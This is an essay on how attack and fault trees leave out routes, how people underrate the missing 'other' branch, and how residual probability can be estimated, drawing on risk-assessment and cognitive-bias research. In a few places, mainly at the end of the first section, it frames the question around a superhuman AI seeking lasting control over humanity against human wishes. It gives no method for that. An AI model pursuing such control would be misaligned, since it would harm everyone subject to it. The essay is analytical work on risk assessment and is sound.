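# Unmodeled Branches in Attack Trees and Their Weight Against a Superhuman Attacker

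## Attack trees and what a missing branch does to the result

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The goal is the root, at the top of the diagram. The branches below it split the goal into alternatives and steps, which are split further until each item is simple enough to judge by itself. Security analysts use attack trees to find a system's weak points, compare defenses, and sometimes estimate the chance that an attack will succeed. People who study AI risk have borrowed the method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, uses tree-like models to estimate how much AI adds to the danger of cyberattacks.

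A tree of this kind covers only the routes its builders thought of. A real route to the goal that is absent from the tree is an unmodeled branch, and the number calculated at the root leaves it out. How much this matters depends on the arithmetic and on the attacker. The omissions may have little effect on the result for an ordinary burglar, but they could account for most of it for a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including finding ways to reach a goal.

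### A tree for a safe

Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace the name "attack tree" to a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, though people usually credit the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who wrote about the idea for a programmers' magazine a year later. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, takes a physical safe as his example. Slightly shortened, his tree looks like this:

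- Open the safe (the root, an OR gate)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later
  - Learn the combination (OR gate)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR gate)
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND gate)
        - Listen in on the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination

An OR gate succeeds if any branch below it succeeds, while an AND gate needs all of them. Items with nothing below them are leaves, and a route is any set of leaves enough to reach the root. Bribing the owner is a complete route. Listening in on a conversation is only half of one, because the owner must also mention the information the attacker needs.

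The analyst gives each leaf a value and works upward. Schneier does this with dollar costs. An OR gate costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND gate costs the sum of its branches. In his made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the safe's combination. If the defender pays that person better and a bribe then costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to the next cheapest route, which Schneier presumes is hiring thugs to make threats.

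That result is useful, but it depends entirely on the list. If an unlisted attack could open the safe for $25,000, the pay raise added $5,000 of security, not the $40,000 the tree shows. Schneier calls his sample tree incomplete. He recommends having other people add to a tree, over months if necessary, but concedes that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a textbook on threat modeling, describes a possible missing branch for the safe, which is to pour liquid nitrogen on the metal and hit it with a hammer. He adds that nobody can know how many items a branch should have, so an analyst has no clear way to tell when to stop looking.

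### From accidents to opponents

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which diagram accidents in the same way. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, date the fault tree to 1961, when Bell Labs used it to study ballistic missiles, and the first security version to 1991. They show that in their basic forms the two are mathematically identical, with the same gates and the same logic for working out which combinations of leaves reach the root. The difference is that the leaves of a fault tree happen by chance, as when a valve fails, while an attacker chooses the leaves of an attack tree.

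Engineers openly accept that fault trees are incomplete. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) cautions that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those the analyst considers realistic. This rule is tolerable for accidents, because a valve fails at the same rate whether or not an engineer wrote the failure down, and a cause that everyone overlooked because it is rare stays rare. An attacker, however, can search for the overlooked cause and find a route that the defender probably hasn't guarded.

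The US Department of Homeland Security built a large tree model of bioterrorism in 2006, and the National Academies objected in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* that it treated terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. Brown and Cox (2011) make the same criticism in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, arguing that terrorists gather information and research different attacks before they choose one, and that methods designed for engineered systems don't handle this well. In a reply published the same year, Brown and Cox (2011) add that an estimate of what an adversary will do can defeat itself, because an adversary who learns that the defender thinks a route unlikely has a reason to take it.

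The National Academies' committee proposed several models in which the attacker chooses the most damaging option instead of drawing one at random. These models correct how the attacker chooses, but the analyst still writes the list of options. Red teaming, in which people play the adversary and try to win, is the committee's suggestion that could most directly add options to that list. The committee recommended it partly as an inexpensive way to discover what decision makers had overlooked.

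### What the missing branch does to the number

Suppose a tree has three routes under an OR gate at the root, with success probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. If the routes are independent, the attacker fails only when all three fail, so

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 0.097.

To allow for what is missing, the analyst can add one more branch under the gate and label it "other". This is a residual branch, and its probability is the residual probability, written P_U. With P_K for the probability from the listed routes and P_T for the total,

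P_T = 1 − (1 − P_K)(1 − P_U).

Adding a residual probability of 0.10 for unlisted routes raises the total from about 0.097 to about 0.187, nearly doubling it without any change to the listed routes.

Residual branches do appear in practice. Shostack reprints a tree of workplace fraud from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that includes boxes marked "Other" beside the named schemes, without numbers. The equivalent in statistics is the "leak" term, which stands for causes outside the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the leak term is important but sets it to zero for simplicity. The paper does not claim to have listed every path. In the notation above, however, setting the term to zero means P_U = 0, which is about the only value that an analyst who admits to gaps can rule out.

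The formula assumes that routes succeed or fail independently, which is a shaky assumption with a capable attacker. A missing route might work mostly in the cases where a listed route also works, for instance if a very skilled attacker succeeds at everything and a clumsy one at nothing. With complete overlap, a residual probability of 0.10 raises the total only to 0.10. If the missing route works only where all the listed ones fail, the total is about 0.197. The independent figure of 0.187 is near the top of that range, so with strong overlap the missing branch would add much less to the total than the formula implies.

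Analysts also commonly read an OR gate as the probability of the best route alone. Kordy and colleagues describe two hypothetical attackers from a 2005 paper by Yager, one who tries every available action until something works and one who picks the single action most likely to succeed. The OR formula fits the persistent attacker. For the attacker who gets one try, the probability at the root is that of the best route, and the other routes don't affect it. Budde and colleagues give a small tree with a total probability of 0.455 and a best-route probability of 0.35, and they note that analysts normally use the total for accidents and the best route for attacks.

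On the best-route reading, the example tree has a value of 0.05. A missing route of 0.10 exceeds the best listed one, so the true value is 0.10, double the estimate. A missing route of 0.04 would leave the best-route value at 0.05 but raise the total under the OR formula from 0.097 to 0.133. The two readings differ most when the missing part consists of many weak routes. Ten unlisted routes of 0.01 each would raise the OR total to about 0.183 and leave the best-route value at 0.05.

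The right reading depends on whether the attacker can try again after a failed attempt. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* allows for both cases in one model. Besides OR and AND gates, it has a "CHOICE" gate for mutually exclusive alternatives. For example, an intruder can smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but once he commits to one, he can't risk exposure by using the other.

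The best-route reading is less cautious than its reputation suggests. *How hard can it be?* (2024), which applies it to real attack campaigns, describes the attacker as omniscient and the result as a safe upper bound on known attacker capabilities. The word "known" is important because this attacker knows only what the analyst knows, which is the tree and every probability in it. The maximum therefore doesn't account for any route missing from the tree.

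### Which way the error runs

The omissions so far have been missing branches under an OR gate, which make the estimate too low. A missing requirement under an AND gate makes it too high, because the attacker must also complete a step the analyst left out. Suppose the 0.05 route consists of two steps with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. If it also requires an unlisted third step with a probability of 0.4, the route's probability is 0.02, and the total for the tree falls from 0.097 to about 0.068.

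Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, give this a formal basis. They model a system as a set of states with transitions between them, and an attack as a path from one state to another. They compare the paths that reach a goal with the paths that satisfy the branches drawn beneath it. Their example is a building with a safe in the back room, which an intruder can enter through a window or through two doors with a camera on the way. When they add a window in the roof, a path can reach the safe without satisfying either branch. They call this Under-Match, meaning that the branches are sufficient for the goal but not necessary. In Over-Match, the branches are necessary but not sufficient. To get in by the doors, an intruder must switch off the camera and reach the back room, but could do both and still fail, for example by passing the camera before switching it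 off.

Audinot and colleagues argue that a defender needs Over-Match, because a tree with this property contains every real attack, even if it also includes some that aren't real. They also expect that a tree made by a person will rarely fit the system exactly. Software can test the fit, but only against a model of the system, which someone also has to write. Before they added the roof window to their model, the two branches at the root counted as a perfect match.

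The two errors can occur in the same tree, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel, particularly when the estimate is low. In the example, the estimate is 0.097, so correcting for forgotten requirements can lower it by at most 0.097, while correcting for forgotten routes can raise it by up to 0.903.

Alternatives can also be missing far below the root. Suppose the same 0.05 route, with its steps of 0.5 and 0.1, has an unlisted way to do the hard step that works half the time. The hard step now has a probability of 0.55, the route 0.275, and the whole tree about 0.31. The analyst's original estimate for the tree was too low by a factor of three, even though all three top-level routes were listed correctly.

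*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that when experts judge a broad step, such as whether a state-backed group gets into a network, they can account for methods that nobody has listed. Splitting the step into explicit pathways "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities", so the paper advises against splitting where the choice of pieces would introduce more error than a single overall estimate.

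### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the list

Analysts know that their leaf probabilities are rough, and they usually attach ranges to them. Even generous ranges don't account for missing branches.

The nuclear industry has long distinguished between these doubts. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) define parameter uncertainty as doubt about the input values of events in the model, such as how often a pump fails. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about contributors to risk that the model leaves out. (They have a separate category, model uncertainty, for cases where experts disagree about how to represent something.) When an omission is known, such as earthquakes left out of a plant's assessment, an analyst can often calculate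 an upper limit on the missing risk. Drouin and colleagues offer no such calculation for unknown omissions, which they leave to other protections, such as safety margins.

Simulation is the standard treatment of parameter uncertainty, but it can't account for missing branches. The computer draws a value for each leaf from its range, calculates the root, and repeats this thousands of times. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does this with ranges elicited from experts. The results show the uncertainty about the listed events, but no draw includes a route that isn't in the tree. In the three-route example, if the errors in the leaves are independent, the average of the simulated totals depends only on the average of each leaf. The analyst can make the ranges as wide as she likes, and as long as the leaf averages stay at 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the average total will stay at 0.097.

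Wide ranges raise the upper end, and a true total of 0.187 may well fall inside them. But the listed routes alone would reach that total only if the estimates were much too low, for example if all three were low by a factor of two, or the largest by a factor of nearly three. One missing route of 0.10 would produce the same total even if every estimate were correct.

### When the attacker searches better than the analyst

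An attack tree lists only the routes that the analyst and her reviewers found. That may be good enough against a burglar, since a professional who has studied safes for months has probably thought of most of what the burglar will think of. A superhuman attacker may find routes that no analyst found, and may prefer them because nobody is guarding them. Brown and Cox note that when an attacker can make finer distinctions than the analyst, the probabilities of the attacker's actions may not even be defined in the analyst's terms. The residual branch still needs a value, P_U, and a tree that omits the branch implicitly sets it to zero. The open questions are how large P_U should be for such an attacker, what evidence could fix it, and whether it outweighs all the listed routes combined when the attacker is an AI trying to gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes.

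## Why trees miss routes and why people underrate what is missing

The people who estimate the weight of the residual branch usually also drew the tree. They have already missed some routes, and experiments since the 1970s suggest that they will also underrate how much those routes matter.

### How routes get left out

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists cases in which experts overlooked a way for things to go wrong. The cases are accidents, but attack trees have the same kinds of gap.

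Sometimes the flaw is in a part that everyone knows about. DDT came into wide and uncontrolled use before scientists had considered its side effects, so an early list of its risks would have omitted the ones that later mattered. The equivalent in computer security is an undiscovered bug in a program known to be running. This kind of gap is fairly easy to allow for. If the tree already has a leaf for breaking into the mail server, the analyst can raise that leaf's probability to account for undiscovered bugs.

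Known parts can also combine unexpectedly. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency core cooling systems, but their electrical cables ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five. The plant's engineers were familiar with every part of this route. In a fault tree, the five systems would sit under an AND gate. If each failed with a probability of 0.01 (a made-up figure), the gate would give one chance in ten billion that all of them fail. If a fire that reaches all the cables had a probability of one in ten thousand, it would be a million times more likely than that.

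Other routes are missing because they involve something the analyst never meant to include. At Three Mile Island, poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems and made them worse. A tree that covers only pumps and valves leaves out such mistakes. Slovic and colleagues also mention dams and levees, which make people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but the average yearly loss ends up higher than before, and a model that covers only the water leaves out the building that causes the increase.

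The last cause is a false assumption about what is possible. When the Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed the unwarranted confidence of engineers who were certain they had solved the serious problems that came up during construction. About 1 new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability. In a case like this, somebody has thought of the route and ruled it out. Reviewers who share the assumption will rule out the same branch, so review may not catch the mistake.

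These causes overlap. The designers at Browns Ferry, for example, also wrongly assumed that their five systems would fail independently. Several of the causes stem from a habit of listing what has already happened. Slovic and colleagues quote Robert Kates, who studied flood plain residents in 1962 and wrote of their inability "to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". The managers he studied treated the most recent floods as an upper limit on what they could lose.

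### Checking a tree against a model of the system

Software can catch some of these gaps. *Attack Trees: A Notion of Missing Attacks* (Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an analyst whose home alarm is switched off from outside. She may write in her tree that an intruder deactivates the alarm and then goes through the door. Her tree then leaves out an intruder who goes in first and has a few seconds to find the switch, even if the alarm in the building she is analyzing works that way.

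To find such gaps, they put a model of the system next to the tree. It has states and transitions like the model of Audinot and colleagues, but here each transition carries the name of an action. The tree then corresponds to a set of paths in the model:

- A leaf stands for every single transition that carries the name of its action.
- An OR gate stands for all the paths of its branches together.
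- An AND gate stands for paths made up of one path from each branch, in any order. The pieces may overlap, but every step must belong to at least one of them.
- A sequential AND gate joins the branches' paths end to end in a fixed order.

They also define "weak" AND gates, which allow other actions in between. These are for steps that the attacker doesn't carry out, such as a backup generator switching the alarms back on after the intruder has cut the power.

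A missing attack is a path that starts in a state where some path of the tree starts and ends in a state where some path of the tree ends, but isn't one of the tree's own paths. It also can't pass through the same state twice, since otherwise adding a pointless loop to any listed attack would produce a "missing" one. If Π is the set of the tree's paths and cl(Π) is the set of all loop-free paths with the same possible starts and ends, the missing attacks are the paths in cl(Π) that aren't in Π, written cl(Π) \ Π.

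The paper's smallest example has two alarms and four states: both on, only the first off, only the second off, and both off. An intruder can disable the alarms one at a time in either order, or shut down the power, which turns both off at once. Suppose the designer cares only about the first alarm and draws a tree with one leaf, "disable alarm 1". The intruder can take that action when both alarms are on or when only the second is off, so the tree's paths start in one of those two states and end with either only the first off or both off. Three other paths also connect these starting and ending states: disabling alarm 1 and then 2, disabling 2 and then 1, and shutting down the power. Under the paper's definition, all three are missing attacks.

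The first two tell the designer little, because both include the action she already listed. The third is important because an intruder can still cut the power if she protects the building only against someone disabling alarm 1. The output is a list of warnings, and Pinchinat and colleagues leave it to the experts to decide which flagged paths are real attacks.

In another example, the tree requires actions a and b in either order, followed by c and d in either order. The system also lets the attacker get from the same start to the same end by doing b, d, a, c. The tree has all the right actions and is missing only this order. The method is good at finding such missing combinations of known actions.

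To find a missing attack, the procedure guesses three paths, a candidate and two paths that the tree covers. It then checks that the candidate starts where the first covered path starts, ends where the second ends, and isn't covered itself. Most of the computation goes into repeatedly checking whether the tree covers a given sequence of actions. Pinchinat and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves it efficiently for every large tree. It becomes easy if no action appears twice and the tree has no weak gates. Deciding whether a tree has any missing attack is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, the class of problems where a "no" is easy to check once someone supplies the evidence. For trees without weak gates, they show that this decision problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and co-NP. With weak gates, they couldn't find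 a limit on how long the guessed paths might have to be.

Their open-source prototype handles only the repeated question of whether a tree covers a given sequence. In the demonstration, the tree covers the sequence of the first seven actions and the sequence of the first nine, but not the first eight, a gap that would be hard to see by eye. The user still has to enter the tree and supply the sequences to check.

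As in the roof window example from Audinot and colleagues, a complete version of the tool would find routes missing from the tree, but not routes missing from the model. Pinchinat and colleagues acknowledge that their notion "relies on the model of the system and not on the system itself". If the modeler forgets that the alarms share a power supply, the check produces only the two uninformative warnings.

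The definition's second limit is that it flags a path only if the path ends in a state that some listed attack already reaches. If the tree describes a thief who takes a document and the model also lets him photograph it and leave it there, photographing it may lead to a different final state, in which case the check won't flag it. When none of the listed attacks work in the model, the tree has no start or end states and therefore, by this definition, no missing attacks, however exposed the system is.

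Analysts also have to choose which final states count as success. Mantel and Probst (2019) point out in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* that the usual formal definitions don't settle when an attack has achieved the goal at the root. For example, the definitions leave open whether the goal must hold only at some moment or must keep holding. A moment may be enough for a thief at a cash machine, but lasting control has to keep holding. The set of missing routes changes depending on which requirement the analyst uses.

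Mantel and Probst also say that a model must capture everything relevant to the attacks under consideration, but that too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. An analyst might, for example, leave out bystanders who are irrelevant to those attacks. This is sensible for known attacks but circular for unknown ones, because nobody can tell which bystanders matter to an attack nobody has thought of. Formal checking therefore helps mostly with unexpected combinations. An undiscovered bug, a part outside the scope or a false assumption will probably be missing from the model as well as the tree, particularly if the same person wrote both. Someone then has to judge how much probability to leave for it.

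### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people make that judgment. Their fault tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The main branches listed specific causes, such as lights left on or loose battery terminals.

One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw versions that were each missing three of the main branches. Everyone had to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car wouldn't start, and estimate how many of the delays each branch caused, with the estimates adding up to 100. The instructions included a warning that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which was why the tree had a branch for other problems.

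The "other" branch in a pruned tree has to cover everything it covered in the full tree, plus the three branches that the researchers removed. If people noticed what was missing, its share would grow by the combined share of those branches. Slovic and colleagues give the average answers:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | removed |
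| Starting system | 0.195 | removed | 0.357 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | removed |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | removed | 0.343 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | removed |
| Mischief | 0.051 | removed | 0.073 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| What "other" should have been | | 0.468 | 0.611 |

The removed branches had accounted for 0.390 in the full tree, so "other" should have risen sixfold in the first pruned group, from 0.078 to 0.468. Instead it almost doubled, absorbing only about a sixth of the removed share. In the second pruned group, "other" absorbed just over a quarter. The rest went to the branches people could still see. The battery's share rose from 0.264 to 0.432, even though people had no new information about batteries.

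These numbers are shares of a fixed 100 failures, while an attack tree is supposed to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed at all. Misjudging the shares doesn't necessarily mean misjudging the total, but a second study by the same researchers suggests that people do both. It replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

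The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "other" 0.060. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave it 0.215, but should have given it 0.441 to be consistent with the first group. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the laypeople. That is a bit harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", while the students who saw the same tree moved 16%. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still gave the missing part less than half of what they should have, despite their familiarity with the machine.

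These studies compare the groups' answers with each other, not with the true frequency of dead batteries. The experiment therefore shows that the answers depend on what the tree displays, but not that the people who saw the full tree had the right numbers. Later work gives some reason to think that those numbers were too high for the branches people could see.

### Why "other" comes out too low

The researchers attribute this underrating to availability. People judge something likely if examples come easily to mind, and a branch labeled "all other problems" brings none to mind. Slovic and colleagues summarize the result as "out of sight, out of mind".

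Other explanations are less damning. People may trust whoever drew the tree and assume an expert would have listed the main causes, in which case a low estimate for "other" would be a fair inference. Or the categories may be vague, so that someone who thinks of an ignition fault files it under "engine" because the ignition branch is gone. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all of these explanations by varying how credible the story behind the tree was and by having people generate causes and sort them into categories as separate tasks. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity adds to the problem when designers can't make the categories clear. People had definite expectations about what a credible tree looks like, but credibility caused none of the shortfall.

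The part due to ambiguity does less harm in an attack tree. If an analyst counts an unlisted trick under a listed branch, its probability is in the wrong place but still contributes to the root, whereas a trick the analyst never thinks of contributes nothing.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found the same shortfall among professional managers. They reduced it by having the managers generate more causes, as we would expect if availability is the problem.

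But that remedy can backfire. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, asked people to list either a few or many reasons for failure. Those asked for many gave "other" a smaller share, because they found the task difficult and took that as a sign that there weren't many other problems. In further experiments, this happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject. People who knew more based their answers on the reasons they recalled, not on how hard it was to recall them, which may be why the exercise worked for the managers. Ofir also found that knowledgeable people were less biased to begin with, although they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

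If an analyst spends an afternoon looking for one more way into a building and finds nothing, her failure is some evidence about what another person like her would find. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can search in ways she can't.

### Naming a route makes it look likelier

In the 1978 experiments, adding detail to the tree made little difference, but people also thought a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain both this effect and the pruning result with a general account of probability judgment. They propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

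In the theory, every description A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person has in mind for it. The judged probability that A is true, and not its alternative B, is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide as an example. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same event, but the longer description generally gets at least as much support, and the two parts judged separately get at least as much again:

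s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger).

In support theory, dividing a hazard into parts is called unpacking. The more finely someone unpacks a hazard, the more likely the whole seems. Listing the parts may remind people of cases they had overlooked, or it may only make the cases more vivid.

The pruning result is the same effect in reverse. "All other problems" packs many possibilities into one description, so people give it less support than they would give those possibilities if judged one by one. Koehler and colleagues measure the loss with a factor w, the support for the packed remainder divided by the summed support of its parts. Suppose exactly one of four possibilities is true, each has a support of 1, and w is 0.5. A person who judges one of them against "something else" gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.4. If she judges the other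 three the same way, her four probabilities add up to 1.6 instead of 1.

Totals above 1 do occur. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people at Stanford that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences, and had them judge the probability of each major separately. Only 7 gave totals of 1 or less. The totals were higher when the clue about the student fitted all four majors well (a statistics course, say) than when it fitted none of them (a physics course). In the model that Koehler and colleagues fitted to these judgments, w falls as the support for the named possibility rises, which means that people think less about the alternatives when they have a strong candidate in front of them.

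If that carries over to attack trees, analysts who learn that an attacker is better funded or more skilled would discount the unlisted routes more heavily, because every listed route would look stronger. They would do this even though more skilled attackers are the most likely to have unlisted routes.

Professionals are prone to unpacking too. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced staff at large international accounting firms more than doubled their estimate of a hypothesis after the researchers split it into four equivalent ones. Doubling the 0.05 route in the three-route tree from the previous section would raise the total from 0.097 to about 0.144, although the attacker can do nothing new. Expressing probabilities in words doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports it for lists of possible diagnoses on verbal, numerical and combined scales, and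 the effect was stronger when the list broke the "other" diagnosis into its parts.

Search-and-rescue planners routinely work with a residual branch. They divide the map into segments, give each a probability of containing the missing person, and give some probability to the "rest of the world". In *Cognition in the Woods*, Hill (2012) presented a fictional lost hunter to 32 planners, who had taken part in about 76 incidents each on average. Hill first asked for the chance that the hunter had left the search area, then asked half of the planners to judge five specific ways of leaving it. This half had first put the chance at 0.19, and their estimates for the five exits summed to 0.72 on average. When Hill asked for the overall chance again, they raised it only to 0.22.

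The hunter didn't exist, so there is no true answer to show which figure was better. But the planners who divided up the search area instead gave its segments a total probability of 1.07, which is impossible. The large gap between 0.72 and 0.22 also matters for attack trees, because a tree uses the sum of the parts and doesn't include the overall judgment. Experience didn't protect the planners, and those who had planned the most searches were, if anything, more likely to raise their overall estimate after considering the parts, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

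Planners who give the "rest of the world" too low a starting probability can lose critical time. As they search segments and find nothing, they use Bayes' theorem to shift probability to the places they haven't searched, but the speed of the shift depends on the starting value. Suppose a sweep of the whole area would find the hunter 80% of the time if he were there. After a sweep that finds nothing, a starting value of 0.17 for the rest of the world rises to about 0.51, while a starting value of 0.05 rises only to about 0.21. According to Hill, the most common reason for not finding someone in reasonable time is that the person had left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it.

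The inflation also grows with the number of branches. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a model in which people estimate a probability by calling a limited number of cases to mind, and then shade the result toward the middle because the sample is small. For an unlikely event, that means shading upward. With N cases and a shading parameter α, splitting an event into M parts raises the sum of the estimates above the estimate for the whole by

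(M − 1) × α / (N + 2α).

With N = 100 and α = 1, five branches add about 0.04 and twenty add about 0.19. The formula doesn't include the branches' true probabilities, so the relative error is largest in a tree with many small leaves. As predicted, experimenters have found that the error grows with the number of parts.

### Reading a long tree

In Hill's experiment, a total of 1.07 was an obvious sign that something was wrong. An attack tree rarely gives such a sign. Its routes don't exclude each other, so their probabilities can add up to more than 1 without any error. The OR formula also keeps the result below 1 whatever the inputs, so inflated leaf probabilities produce a higher but still plausible number at the root.

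A long tree with a small "other" branch therefore probably contains both errors. It gives too much probability to the listed routes, because there are many of them and each has a name, and too little to the "other" branch, because it is a single entry that names no routes. The errors push the total in opposite directions, but both make the missing routes look less likely relative to the listed ones than they are.

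An analyst might put 0.097 on her listed routes and 0.02 on "other", for a total of 0.115. If we correct both figures using the size of the errors in the experiments, we halve the listed part, as for the auditors, and multiply the residual by 3.3, as for the first pruned car tree. The listed part falls to about 0.049 and the residual rises to about 0.067. The total barely changes, at 0.112, but the missing routes go from a fifth of the listed routes' combined probability to more than all of it. Nobody has measured these factors for attack trees, and the total stays nearly the same only because of the numbers chosen here. But any corrections in these directions would shift the balance toward the missing routes.

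So a claim that the listed routes cover most of the risk deserves more suspicion than the total. The length of the tree is weak evidence for that claim, because a longer list makes the listed routes seem to cover more of the risk, whether or not it is more complete.

When a reviewer adds a route and the total goes up, part of the increase may correct a real omission, and part may come only from naming another branch. If "other" previously included the new route, "other" should now shrink. An analyst who leaves it unchanged has raised her estimate of what is still missing, which may be right but should be deliberate.

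Leaving branches whole, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* advises for some steps, doesn't avoid the problem. Experts can allow for unlisted methods, but the car experiment suggests they allow for too few. Hill suggests a compromise for search teams, in which half the planners divide up the search area while the other half work through the ways the missing person could have left it. Attack tree builders could do something similar, or they could repeat the car experiment on their own tree by removing a few branches, giving the pruned tree to colleagues who haven't seen the original, and checking how much of the removed probability those colleagues assign to "other".

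## Estimating the missing part from past surprises

The people in the car experiment had only the tree to work from, and they underestimated "other". Engineers can start from how often similar systems have failed. If a type of rocket fails more often than its fault tree implies, the difference is an estimate of what the tree leaves out, and engineers can calculate it without imagining the missing causes.

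### Working backward from the total

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, developed a method of this kind for NASA. It has four steps:

1. Add an event called "unknown causes" under an OR gate at the top of the tree, next to the listed causes. This is the residual branch, and subsystems lower down can have one too.
2. Ask experts how likely the system is to fail from any cause at all, judging by their experience with similar systems. This is P_T.
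3. Calculate the probability from the listed causes in the usual way, from the leaves up. This is P_K.
4. Solve for the residual probability, P_U.

The last step rearranges the OR formula, P_T = 1 − (1 − P_K)(1 − P_U), into

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

The second step supplies most of the information. Everett and Dezfuli note that failure rates for launch vehicles have historically not fallen below about 1 in 200 launches, so experts can reasonably doubt that a new design will do better than about 1 in 500. If the new rocket's tree gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the experts settle on 1 in 500, the formula assigns about 95% of the risk to unknown causes.

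In Everett and Dezfuli's worked example, P_K averages 0.1 and P_T averages 0.3. Those averages alone would give a P_U of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. They instead use ranges, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for P_K and 0.1 for P_T, and have a computer draw 10,000 pairs of values. They match the draws so that a high P_K always comes with a correspondingly high P_T, because they assume that something like poor safety management would make listed and unlisted causes worse together. P_U then averages about 0.23.

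The formula also assumes that listed and unlisted causes strike independently. Everett and Dezfuli argue that analysts have studied the listed causes closely, so a cause they missed probably has little to do with the listed ones. The answer doesn't depend much on this assumption. With P_K at 0.1 and P_T at 0.3, P_U would be 0.20 if unlisted causes struck only when no listed cause did, and 0.30 if they also struck every time a listed cause did. In both cases, unlisted causes add 0.2 to the total.

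### What a low tree result should do to the total

If the analyst holds P_T fixed at 0.3 and her tree gives 0.02 instead of 0.1, P_U rises from 0.22 to 0.29. A safer-looking tree therefore raises the estimate for unknown causes. That can't be entirely right, because a low result from a fairly thorough tree is some evidence that the system is safer than the experts thought.

Everett and Dezfuli deal with this by introducing a completeness factor, the share of the total probability that the listed causes account for:

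C = P_K / P_T.

A factor of 1 means that the tree captures all of the risk. In their example the factor averages 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the analyst expects the tree to capture roughly 20% to 40% of the risk. She then uses Bayes' theorem to update her estimate of the total. For each possible total, she calculates how likely her tree's result would be, given her beliefs about the tree's completeness, and shifts her belief toward the totals that make the result more likely.

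A tree result of 0.1 is close to what those beliefs predict (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so it should barely change the estimate of the total. A result of 0.02 is surprisingly low. If we keep the same beliefs and, for simplicity, treat the tree's result as exact, the middle estimate of the total falls from about 0.29 to 0.14, and P_U is about 0.12. The implied completeness factor also falls to 0.14. The analyst treats the low result partly as evidence that the system is safer than she thought and partly as evidence that her tree is missing more than she thought.

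How she divides the surprise between her beliefs depends on how sure she was of each. If she had been certain that the tree captured exactly 30% of the risk, a result of 0.02 would have lowered her estimate of the total risk to 0.067.

One objection is that the method requires beliefs that analysts may not have, about the total and about completeness at every level of the tree. Everett and Dezfuli reply that a standard analysis also includes a belief about completeness, that the factor is 1, which they call "the most optimistic assumption possible". This is a good reply to anyone who would leave out the residual branch, but it doesn't establish what the factor should be, and the 0.3 in their example is only an illustration.

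### How much early risk models missed

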